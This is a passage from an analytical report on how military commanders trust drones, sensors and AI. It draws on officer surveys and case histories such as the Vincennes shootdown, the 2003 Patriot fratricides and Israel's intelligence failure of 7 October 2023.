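Trust based on shared danger falls under what Lee and See call purpose. A pilot who risks being shot down to help the troops below gives them strong evidence that he cares what happens to them, but much weaker evidence that he can tell friend from enemy. A frightened pilot who makes one fast pass may identify people less accurately than one who can watch safely for an hour.

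One controller told the researchers that aircrew who were afraid would not come to help, but that those who thought they could do it would do everything possible. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, took this as an argument for drones, because a remote pilot can ignore the danger to his aircraft. Howard had worked with both drones and crewed aircraft as an air controller in Iraq. He and Askonas added that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had shot down no fixed-wing aircraft on these missions, so hardly any respondent could have experienced the scenario behind the 63% figure.

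They also questioned the fear of friendly fire. Drones had caused one documented friendly-fire incident involving American troops in the two wars. Crewed aircraft had caused dozens, but they had also carried out most of the strikes. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), a reply by nine military authors, most of them drone pilots, put the drones' share of Air Force strikes in the Middle East and neighbouring regions at about 7% in 2015 and 9% in 2016. If drones had made 8% of strikes throughout both wars and were as error-prone as crewed aircraft, there would have been about two drone incidents for every 24 crewed ones. One incident instead of two is weak evidence that drones were safer, but the record does not support the belief that they were more dangerous.

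Controllers had reasons to doubt the drone crews' preparation. According to Anderson and colleagues, since September 2001 Air Force Predators had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighters. If a controller knew this and asked for a fighter, their trust may have been well calibrated. Macdonald and Schneider did not try to establish whether the controllers' preferences were correct, so their survey cannot show that controllers relied too little on drones.

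### Experience with drones

Askonas and Howard themselves attributed the controllers' views to unfamiliarity with drones. They argued that, outside special operations, armed drones had been too scarce before about 2010 for most controllers to have worked with them, and that the Marine Corps still had none of its own. If they were right, controllers with more experience should have been more favourable to drones.

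Macdonald and Schneider replied with previously unpublished figures. Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having directed an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference to respondents' preferences. On average, only 20% of the aircraft missions respondents had directed involved drones. Respondents above that average were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten if experience had no effect.

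Personal contact appeared to have a somewhat larger effect. Controllers had met the crew of a crewed aircraft face to face before a mission 12% of the time, compared with 6% for a drone crew. They had spoken by telephone with the crew of a crewed aircraft 30% of the time, compared with 13% for a drone crew. Among controllers who had more contact than average with drone crews, the share who preferred drones doubled, as did the share with no preference. Chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in nine. Macdonald and Schneider did not give the starting share. If it rose from 5% to 10%, for example, most controllers' preferences would have been unchanged.

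Both results are in the direction Askonas and Howard would expect, but they are too weak to settle the argument. Few respondents had much experience of drones or contact with their crews, so any effect was hard to detect. Even a clear correlation could have had another explanation, since controllers who already liked drones may have asked for them more often and got to know the crews.

The sample adds to the uncertainty. Macdonald and Schneider recruited by snowball sampling, asking respondents to suggest others, so the survey may over-represent groups of colleagues with similar opinions. The usual statistical tests assume a random sample. For security reasons, they also did not ask who belonged to special operations units, whose controllers had worked most with drones. Anderson and colleagues objected that fires observers are not qualified to control air strikes, and that about half of Marine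 controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. These are good criticisms, although drone pilots also have an interest in the matter.

Macdonald and Schneider accepted that their data covered only one period, but argued that emotional responses still matter because people use emotions to process information and make decisions in combat. That is true, but feelings about the Predator in 2014 are a poor guide to how much anyone should rely on a different drone today.

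### From strike aircraft to sensors

The survey concerned air strikes, which depend on a sensor, a weapon, a radio link and the judgement of whoever releases the weapon. A controller might distrust any of these. He was also choosing between two human observers, one overhead and one watching through a camera, since people interpret the picture from a Predator just as a pilot interprets the view from a cockpit. He therefore did not have to choose between a human and a non-human source in the sense that matters to an intelligence staff.

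The complaint about drones' narrow field of view applies directly to intelligence. An analyst watching drone footage of a courtyard may not know that a school bus has stopped just outside the frame. This doubt is about the sensor, and it would be justified however brave or committed the drone's crew were. CNAS argues that better drones could resolve many of the troops' concerns. Wider cameras might well help with this one, but they would not reassure a controller who wants the pilot to share his danger.

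Comfort probably matters less at a headquarters, where a mistaken report seldom endangers the planners themselves. The risks other people took to get the information might still influence them. A scout who crawled within sight of an enemy column has shown commitment that a buried sensor cannot. But he may have had ten seconds to count the vehicles, and a staff that admires his courage could easily give his count too much weight.

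Americans also used these drones far more often to find and follow targets than to hit them. Anderson and colleagues report that Predators and Reapers, a larger version of the same design, had some part in 50,301 of 61,723 air strikes (81%), whether finding the target, destroying it or something in between. In the two years for which they give a breakdown, drones released the weapons in fewer than 10% of strikes. This fits what Lee and See call functional specificity, with commanders trusting a drone to find the enemy but not to bomb him. A simpler explanation, however, is that drones can stay overhead for hours and fighters can carry more bombs.

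### What senior officers said about AI

Surveys about artificial intelligence cover intelligence collection but describe the technology only in outline. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. The American forces select these officers from among their most promising, and many future generals and admirals come from these courses. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge a series of descriptions whose features vary at random.

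Each officer read nine descriptions of "a new AI-enabled military technology" that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people had over it, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved and who regulated it. After each description, the officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

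Varying the features of the descriptions at random isolates the effect of each one. Descriptions with maximum precision had, on average, the same mixture of purposes, casualties and regulations as those with moderate precision, so if officers rated them higher, the reason was either precision or chance. The table gives the average rating for all descriptions that shared a feature, with the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

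| Feature of the description | Average trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Used for intelligence collection | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Used for protection | 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| Control shared between people and machine | 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
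| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| American regulation | 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Most civilian casualties | 0.47 | 0.43 to 0.50 |

The officers trusted AI for intelligence collection more than for strikes, by about 0.07. They preferred shared control to both full autonomy and fully manual operation. Full autonomy bothered them most when the technology carried out strikes. The technology's location on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, and neither did its adoption by China or Russia.

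Most of these effects are modest. A rating of 0.68 corresponds to about 3.7 on the original five-point scale, between neutral and moderate trust. Raising precision from moderate to maximum added a little under half a point. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect, with trust falling by 0.31, or about a point and a quarter, from the fewest deaths to the most. One officer said he was willing to accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

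Another officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Setting a numerical requirement is sensible, but if only one candidate building in twenty is a command post, half of the buildings such a system identifies as command posts could still be something else.

The 0.68 for intelligence collection should be read with care, because the officers rated a military technology rather than a source or a report, and were not asked to compare it with an agent or a scout. Because the features varied independently, some officers would have had to judge an intelligence system associated with more than a thousand civilian deaths. Lushenko acknowledges that such combinations may seem unrealistic, but argues that they resemble the uncertainty of military planning. These combinations probably lowered the average, and an ordinary surveillance camera that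 harmed nobody might well have scored higher.

The descriptions also told officers the results of using the technology, including how many people it had killed or saved. An officer who already knows that a system saved 200 soldiers and killed two civilians is judging its record more than deciding whether to depend on it.

Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis, but the scenario mentioned no such decision. When he summarised the same survey for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he described it as a study of working with AI on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the survey with more specific scenarios. That would be worth doing, because he also cites research in which service members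 distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, a small sample that produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko chose officers he could reach, and says that they do not represent the American forces. The large number of ratings makes the averages more precise only for these officers. They answered consistently, giving the same rating 87% of the time when a description appeared twice.

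### Regulation and political approval

The officers seem to have wanted some regulation. International regulation raised their trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it by almost as much. Lushenko stresses the officers' preference for international regulation, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Several officers explained in their comments why they wanted regulation. One said that international oversight was needed to make sure the technology complied with international law and not just American law.

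Officers who thought Congress should approve the use of AI also trusted it more, by 0.14, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, approval could make an officer more willing to use a sensor without making the sensor more accurate. A rule requiring tests in bad weather and against decoys would be a much better reason to trust it.

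### Rank, age and nationality

In November 2023, Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko does not attribute this to misplaced optimism.

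Cadets who accept more false alarms to complete a mission may think that missing a target is worse than striking a wrong one, or they may never have seen what happens after a false alarm. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether the difference between cadets and senior officers comes from rank, age or experience, because most of the senior officers were between 36 and 55 and had served for decades. Cadets at West Point followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which is a reason to doubt that cadets will follow machines blindly.

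Lushenko and Robert Sparrow published a separate study of cadets' attitudes in 2024. According to Lushenko, the respondents accepted some use of AI to support human judgement but did not want to hand decisions over entirely. They also expected its use to comply with domestic and international law. The war-college officers had similar views, so the generations do not seem to differ over whether machines should take over.

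Marina Miron and colleagues studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College in 2025. Lushenko reports that the British officers considered largely the same factors as the American officers he surveyed, whether the decision was tactical, operational or strategic. But two groups can agree that precision and human control matter and still disagree about whether a particular system is precise enough.

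Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed Australian officer cadets about autonomous weapons, and other researchers have studied Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI. Lushenko objects that this work describes attitudes without testing what causes them. This limits its use for finding out whether better precision would raise trust. But a descriptive survey of a whole class of cadets can show how common an opinion is among them, while a small experiment at two war colleges cannot show this for the American forces.

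An intelligence staff would learn more from a survey that showed commanders a drone photograph and a prisoner's statement of known quality and asked which they would act on. Macdonald, Schneider and Lushenko did not ask this. Samet came closer by having captains choose between two conflicting reports, but the captains had only the reports' grades to judge them by.

### When people use what they say they distrust

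Anderson and colleagues objected to the air-controller survey mainly because controllers kept asking for drones in the conditions where almost 90% of respondents had said they preferred a crewed aircraft. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. In Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40% of the coalition's strikes.

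The two sets of figures can be partly reconciled, because controllers can only use the aircraft available. For example, a controller might prefer crewed aircraft nine times out of ten when both types are available. If only a drone can arrive in time in two-thirds of emergencies, he will use drones in all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 70% of his strikes. A reader would need both his survey answers and his strike records to see that he prefers crewed aircraft but mostly uses drones.

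Anderson and colleagues reply that drone strikes kept increasing as more fighter aircraft arrived. This weakens the idea that controllers used drones only because nothing else was available. But much of the fighting had moved into cities, where the drones' small missiles were safer to use near friendly troops than a fighter's bombs. A controller who generally preferred fighters could still have wanted a drone for a strike in a particular alley. Drones also guided fighters' weapons to their targets more than 1,500 times, so controllers did not always have to choose between the two.

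Intelligence staffs face similar constraints when they have only one source on a village that patrols cannot reach. Lushenko also acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. Those conditions could lead officers to rely on a system much more than their survey answers suggest.

Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust a technology because they have watched others use it, and that leaders shape what their subordinates regard as normal. A captain whose general is enthusiastic about a new targeting tool might use it despite private doubts, while a captain in a sceptical unit might ignore a tool he thinks is good. Anonymous surveys can reveal these private opinions, but they cannot show how either captain would act in front of a superior.

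The war-college officers will also make different decisions from the people who read sensor reports. The officers' trust may affect which systems the forces buy, how much testing they demand and what training they fund, even if the officers never use the systems themselves. Whether analysts rely on a system depends much more on the individual report in front of them, which no general rating of AI can predict.

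Anderson and colleagues asked to see Macdonald and Schneider's questionnaire and offered, if it was suitable, to repeat the survey with air-control instructors. A repeat survey would update the results but still measure preferences. A more useful study would record what the same controllers requested during exercises with both kinds of aircraft available, and how accurately each aircraft identified its targets.

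## Case histories of misplaced reliance, 1967 to 2023

After a disaster, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what people did with a particular sensor report, in the best cases second by second, whereas surveys record what officers say they would do. This section examines four such histories, which are an American sensor network in Laos, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the loss of two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, and Israel's failure to foresee the attack of 7 October 2023.

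### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965 did little to stop supplies moving south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and paths through neutral Laos. According to John Correll's *Igloo White*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara lost faith in the bombing and turned to an idea from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, which grew into an electronic barrier. Aircraft eventually dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail, Correll writes.

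The system, code-named Igloo White, began working in late 1967. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, sensors on the ground sent radio signals to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a surveillance centre in Thailand. Staff there interpreted the signals and passed target information to commanders, who sent aircraft to attack. The Vietnam War Commemoration, an American government history programme, says one part of the network watched for vehicles across an area of 100 by 40 kilometres, and another for people on foot across 100 by 20 kilometres. It quotes an Air Force analyst who said in 1971, "We wired the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine".

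A series of signals along a road is fair evidence that something heavy is moving, and the timing gives its speed and direction. The signals cannot reliably show whether an air strike has destroyed anything. If they stopped after an attack, the trucks might be burning, the drivers might have switched off their engines, or the bombs might have wrecked the sensors. Claims of trucks destroyed therefore depended largely on what aircrew thought they had seen, usually at night.

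Claims of destroyed trucks can exceed actual losses even when nobody lies and no sensor fails. Suppose aircrew hit 100 trucks in a month and report them all as destroyed, but 60 are only damaged. Mechanics repair the 60, and aircrew hit 30 of them again, destroying 12. The aircrew have now claimed 130 trucks, but the enemy has lost 52. Traffic counts can also be inflated, because a truck that shuttles along one stretch of road every night triggers the same sensors each time.

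The CIA also had road-watch teams on the trail, small groups of local men who hid near the roads. They could see what kind of vehicle was passing, but only on their own stretch and at the risk of capture. Analysts at the CIA and the DIA came to discount the Air Force's claims of trucks destroyed. Photographs showed far fewer wrecks than the claims implied, and the totals were hard to reconcile with estimates of how many trucks North Vietnam owned. Air Force officers replied that the enemy hauled the wrecks away. This may sometimes have been true, but it could have been used to explain almost any shortage of wrecks.

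The dispute was mostly about how many trucks could be inferred destroyed from the sensor detections. An analyst could trust the sensors to show which roads were busy and still reject the reported number of trucks destroyed. Cutting every claim by the same percentage might have corrected the total, but it would have discounted well-observed strikes as heavily as doubtful ones.

### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

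On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system used radar and computers to track many aircraft and ships at once. The computers recorded the flight on tape, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from his superiors.

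The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the first radar contact. The crew's account differed from the tapes on almost every important point.

| Detail | What crew members reported | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the kind that both civilian and military aircraft send |
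| Altitude near the time of firing | About 7,800 feet | 12,400 to 13,000 feet |
| Vertical movement | Descending | Climbing throughout |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The military code was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the airliner, but his equipment kept reading codes from the area around the airfield, because the reading area moved only when he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner on the ship's large display.

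The captain, Will Rogers, could not easily notice the mistake because the large display showed position, course and speed but not current altitude. People had to read altitude from small text displays at their consoles. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on the officer beside him for information about aircraft. That officer relied on petty officers who were calling out ranges and altitudes.

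According to Fogarty, Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began reporting a descent, and Rogers turned the firing key about 20 seconds later. The officer beside Rogers had the correct altitude available on his console but did not check it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

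Investigators never settled why the petty officer reported a descent. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have misread the range as the altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Three other crew members supported the report, but they may have been repeating what they had heard. One witness remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

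Kahn and colleagues present the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. An operator had entered the first label in the system, "unknown, assumed enemy", under standing instructions for aircraft coming from Iran.

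The system recorded a steady climb, a moderate speed and an ordinary code, all of which fitted an airliner. But a fighter can send the same kind of code, and Crowe thought the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. The crew under-relied on the system by neglecting its accurate measurements, though there was no correct identification for them to reject. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used only the system's information. The crew also relied too much on the ship's equipment when they concluded from a single momentary code reading that the aircraft was a fighter.

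Another American ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, was about 18 miles away. One of its crew judged the contact to be an Iranian civilian flight. A colleague recalled that they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, but the officer did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain also judged the aircraft harmless. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own. The *Vincennes* had good data, but its crew was misreading them, and because the *Sides* captain trusted Aegis, Rogers did not get a correct second opinion.

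The Naval History and Heritage Command offers another explanation for the reported descent. The two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system kept the number from the *Sides*. The old number, 4474, then passed to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty had ruled out a related error, in which two aircraft carry the airliner's final number at once, but his finding does not rule out someone using the old number. The tapes partly support the explanation, because they show the jet flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew attributed to the airliner. However, the old number seems to have left the system before the altitude reports to Rogers went wrong, so the mix-up cannot easily explain the last of those reports.

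Rogers had other reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The aircraft was heading towards his ship and did not answer radio warnings. He had permission to fire once it came within 20 miles but held back at that range, partly because he had detected no radar signals from it. His commander had given permission based on the ship's own report of an F-14. The commander had no time to verify that report, so his approval added no independent evidence.

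Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody in the American forces had been negligent. Crowe thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have settled Rogers's decision by itself, while General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it may have been pivotal. Both views are guesses about what Rogers would have done with a correct report. Crowe recommended that designers look at ways to show on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have spared Rogers from relying on a chain of spoken reports.

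### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles in two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A confused or distracted operator who fails to act therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, argues that Safeguard's rules suited a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error seemed acceptable, but not the crowded lower air where Patriot works. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage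 each step of an interception, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was very pleased with Patriot, and afterwards used less experienced crews and trained them less.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew believed the classification and had permission to defend themselves against such missiles.

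After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so they had the Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Interference between radars then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired. As the Patriot missile approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its seeker found the F-18, and the missile shot it down. The safeguard commanders had added depended on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

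The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three weaknesses. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft by radio code performed very poorly. Patriot batteries exchanged too little information with other radars and headquarters, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the operating rules were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine hostile ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

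A system that seldom made this mistake could still be dangerous. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. By Hawley's count, however, Patriot crews carried out only 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. An officer who considered only the loss rate per flight would think the system extremely safe and could miss how carefully crews needed to check each apparent missile.

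Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing in which officers acknowledged that too few friendly aircraft had been identified in earlier exercises and tests. The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding isolated batteries. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown also considered the battery's isolation a contributing factor, and noted that the aircraft's identification equipment was not working. If the crews' superiors knew that identification was weak and still trained them to depend on the software, the crews' trust in it can hardly be blamed on personal naivety.

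An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because he thought the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and that the evidence against the track looked much clearer once everyone knew about the F-18.

Patriot had also protected the troops below. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force required specific permission for every launch. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can obtain that permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but in another attack, under-reliance on Patriot could have been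 as deadly as the earlier over-reliance.

### Israel before 7 October 2023

Israel surrounded Gaza with a $1.1 billion barrier equipped with cameras, radars, other sensors and remote-controlled weapons. On 7 October 2023 fighters from Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, broke through it and killed about 1,200 people. The army and Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, later said that their intelligence had relied too much on technology and too little on people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. This failure to anticipate an attack is separate from Israel's later use of software to choose targets in Gaza.

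The army's own inquiries, published in early 2025, found that the barrier had created a false sense of security. Ynetnews reports that confidence in it led commanders to station fewer troops along the border. There was also a belief that Military Intelligence "knew everything" and that Hamas was a secondary threat. Confidence in the sensors to detect any approach and in the listeners to hear any plan encouraged the army to take a quiet night as a sign that no attack was coming. Removing troops also made a sensor failure more dangerous, because fewer people were there to respond.

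Sensors and listeners did pick up some warning signs, which reached intelligence officers during the night. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* lists, among others, the activation of dozens of mobile-phone SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket forces. Officers found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened before without an attack. According to Israel National News, a review team later found that the head of Military Intelligence, Aharon Haliva, had rejected a request for an assessment meeting after the SIM activations.

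The officers' argument about past false alarms had some merit. Suppose a mass activation of SIM cards preceded nine in ten large attacks but also happened on three ordinary nights a year. If the chance of a large attack on any given night was one in 10,000, the activation would raise it to only about 1%. An officer could reasonably think an attack very unlikely, but a 1% chance would still justify raising the alert if being caught unprepared were at least a hundred times as bad as a needless alert. The other four signs would raise the chance further unless all five had the same innocent cause, such as an exercise.

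The army's field observers, many of them young women, had given warnings much earlier. According to Israel National News, a review committee led by Major General Sami Turjeman acknowledged in November 2025 that the observers had identified signs of enemy activity well before the war. The observers watch the border through cameras, so their reports combined sensor data with human judgement. Officers who set these warnings aside relied too little on their own surveillance system, while their colleagues put too much trust in the barrier.

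Neglect of human sources in the narrower sense, such as agents inside Hamas, is harder to assess. An agent might have given warning or known nothing, since a careful organisation tells few people about an attack in advance. Any report from him would have gone to the same officers who explained away five other signs. According to i24NEWS, the committee found that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the assault but failed to interpret it. If so, more sources of any kind might not have helped much.

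Mistaken beliefs about Hamas are a rival explanation. After the fighting of 2021, the army concluded it had dealt Hamas a severe blow, and Israeli leaders appeared to think the group wanted calm and economic development. The army's investigators later found that the outcome had encouraged Hamas, according to DW. An officer who believed Hamas did not want a war had a reason to discount warnings from cameras, telephones and people. The committee also found that nobody combined the signs into a complete picture or raised the army's alert level, Ynetnews reports.

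The public record comes largely from officers examining their own institution. *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7*, a Ynetnews commentary, argued that the Intelligence Directorate's inquiries showed it was still entrenched in the thinking that had led to the disaster. DW reported renewed calls for a state commission to investigate the political leadership. An army inquiry is poorly placed to judge those leaders' beliefs about Hamas.

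### Learning from cases chosen because they failed

The quality of the records limits what can be concluded about trust. The *Vincennes* case is unusual because tapes preserved the output of the ship's Aegis system. Hours after the shooting, the crew was still telling superiors that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Without the tapes, investigators might have blamed Aegis for a false reading that it never gave. Even so, nobody could recover what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their displays. For the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

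Each of the three later failures was partly organisational, and better-calibrated trust in sensors would not have corrected all of the problems. Before the *Vincennes* entered the Gulf, Rogers had rearranged his team so that his best air-defence officer sat beside him. That officer then had to handle radio reports as well as advise Rogers, and a less experienced officer was left in charge of the ship's air-defence consoles. The Patriot crews had weak links to other units that might have recognised the aircraft. In Israel, Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, told JNS that decades of centralised command had made units less flexible. He also blamed dependence on technology and the neglect of older habits such as the dawn alert, when soldiers man their posts at first light.

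Prior beliefs are even harder to separate from trust in machines. The *Vincennes* crew accepted a momentary code and overlooked a steady climb, although both readings came from the ship's own equipment. Israeli officers were reassured by the barrier and explained away the telephone signals. In both cases people seem to have favoured evidence that fitted their expectations, whatever its source. Amidon thinks the Son Tay planners did much the same without any software. The Patriot crews are a better example of over-reliance on automation, because they had been trained to accept the system's classifications.

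Hindsight makes the neglected evidence look more obvious than it was. Investigators who know about the airliner can see that the altitude was the important number, but Rogers was also hearing about gunboats, a jammed gun and an Iranian patrol aircraft. Hindsight can also make people who gave warnings look more prescient than they were. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in Iraq. The paper was worth reading, but a prediction that a complex system will eventually cause an accident is hard to prove wrong, and few people remember warnings that came to nothing.

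Selection causes a separate problem, because investigators rarely study decisions that turned out well. Suppose a headquarters follows its sensors in 900 decisions, of which 2% go wrong, and overrules them in 100, of which 10% go wrong. That gives 18 failures from following the sensors and 10 from overruling them. Someone who examined only those 28 failures would find that nearly two-thirds came from following the sensors, and might advise officers to overrule them more often, although overruling was five times as likely to fail. Even the full record could mislead if officers overruled the sensors only in the hardest cases.

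Near misses are more common than disasters, so they would give a better idea of the risk. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, when crews first used Patriot's automatic mode in combat, and says similar incidents occurred in later tests. If the Army had counted these incidents and the friendly aircraft its batteries had tracked without error, it could have estimated the rate of false classifications before sending Patriot back to Iraq.

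## Algorithmic intelligence in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown could compare the crew's memories with the ship's tapes, but the armies fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have published very little about what their software displayed and what people did next. Outsiders depend on official statements, named witnesses, anonymous sources, and inferences from satellite images and video.

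An anonymous statement can be more accurate than an official one. On 7 March 2026, a week after a missile destroyed a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, President Donald Trump told reporters that Iran had done it. Days later, unnamed officials said that military investigators had found the United States responsible, and video and satellite evidence supported their account. For much the same reason, NATO's grading system rates the source and the information separately.

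### Delta and the shared map in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use Delta, software that puts reports from drones, satellites, ground sensors and people on one digital map. Kahn and colleagues describe Delta and two other Ukrainian programs, GIS Arta and Kropyva, as systems that combine battlefield data, let users search it and offer recommendations. Their description relies partly on Ukraine's defence ministry, so it is mainly an official account of what the software does and doesn't establish how far commanders rely on it.

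A shared map makes it easy to compare sources, but it can also lead to circular reporting. A scout who has just seen a drone operator's mark may add a second one for the same gun. To judge the second mark, a commander needs to know who made it, when, and what that person had already seen.

Commanders can also use live video to check what their subordinates tell them. If a company reports that it holds a street but the drone shows enemy soldiers walking down it, something is wrong with the report. An empty street is much harder to interpret, because the company may be sheltering in the cellars. A patrol could also raise a flag for the drone to film and leave an hour later. It is unclear from published descriptions of Delta how often Ukrainian commanders check reports this way, or whether they believe the video or the officer when the two disagree. A commander who always believed the video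 would ignore things a camera cannot record, such as how much ammunition the company has left.

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), he said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing his experience with his own drones, not Delta, and gave no test results, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such technology can do.

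If he is right, there is little reason to trust the software when it detects nothing. Suppose a staff thinks there is a 20% chance that a treeline hides an armoured vehicle, and the software has a false-alarm rate of 10%. With a hit rate of 90%, a failure to detect anything would lower that chance to about 3%, but with a hit rate of 45%, it would lower it only to about 13%. At the lower hit rate, a commander who sent infantry past the treeline because the drone had found nothing would be relying far too heavily on the software.

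### Gospel, Lavender and the level of confidence

In Gaza, the Israeli army has used two controversial systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and the army has acknowledged using it to produce targets quickly. Lavender searches data about people to identify suspected members of armed groups. Both are separate from the surveillance and warning systems that failed on 7 October 2023.

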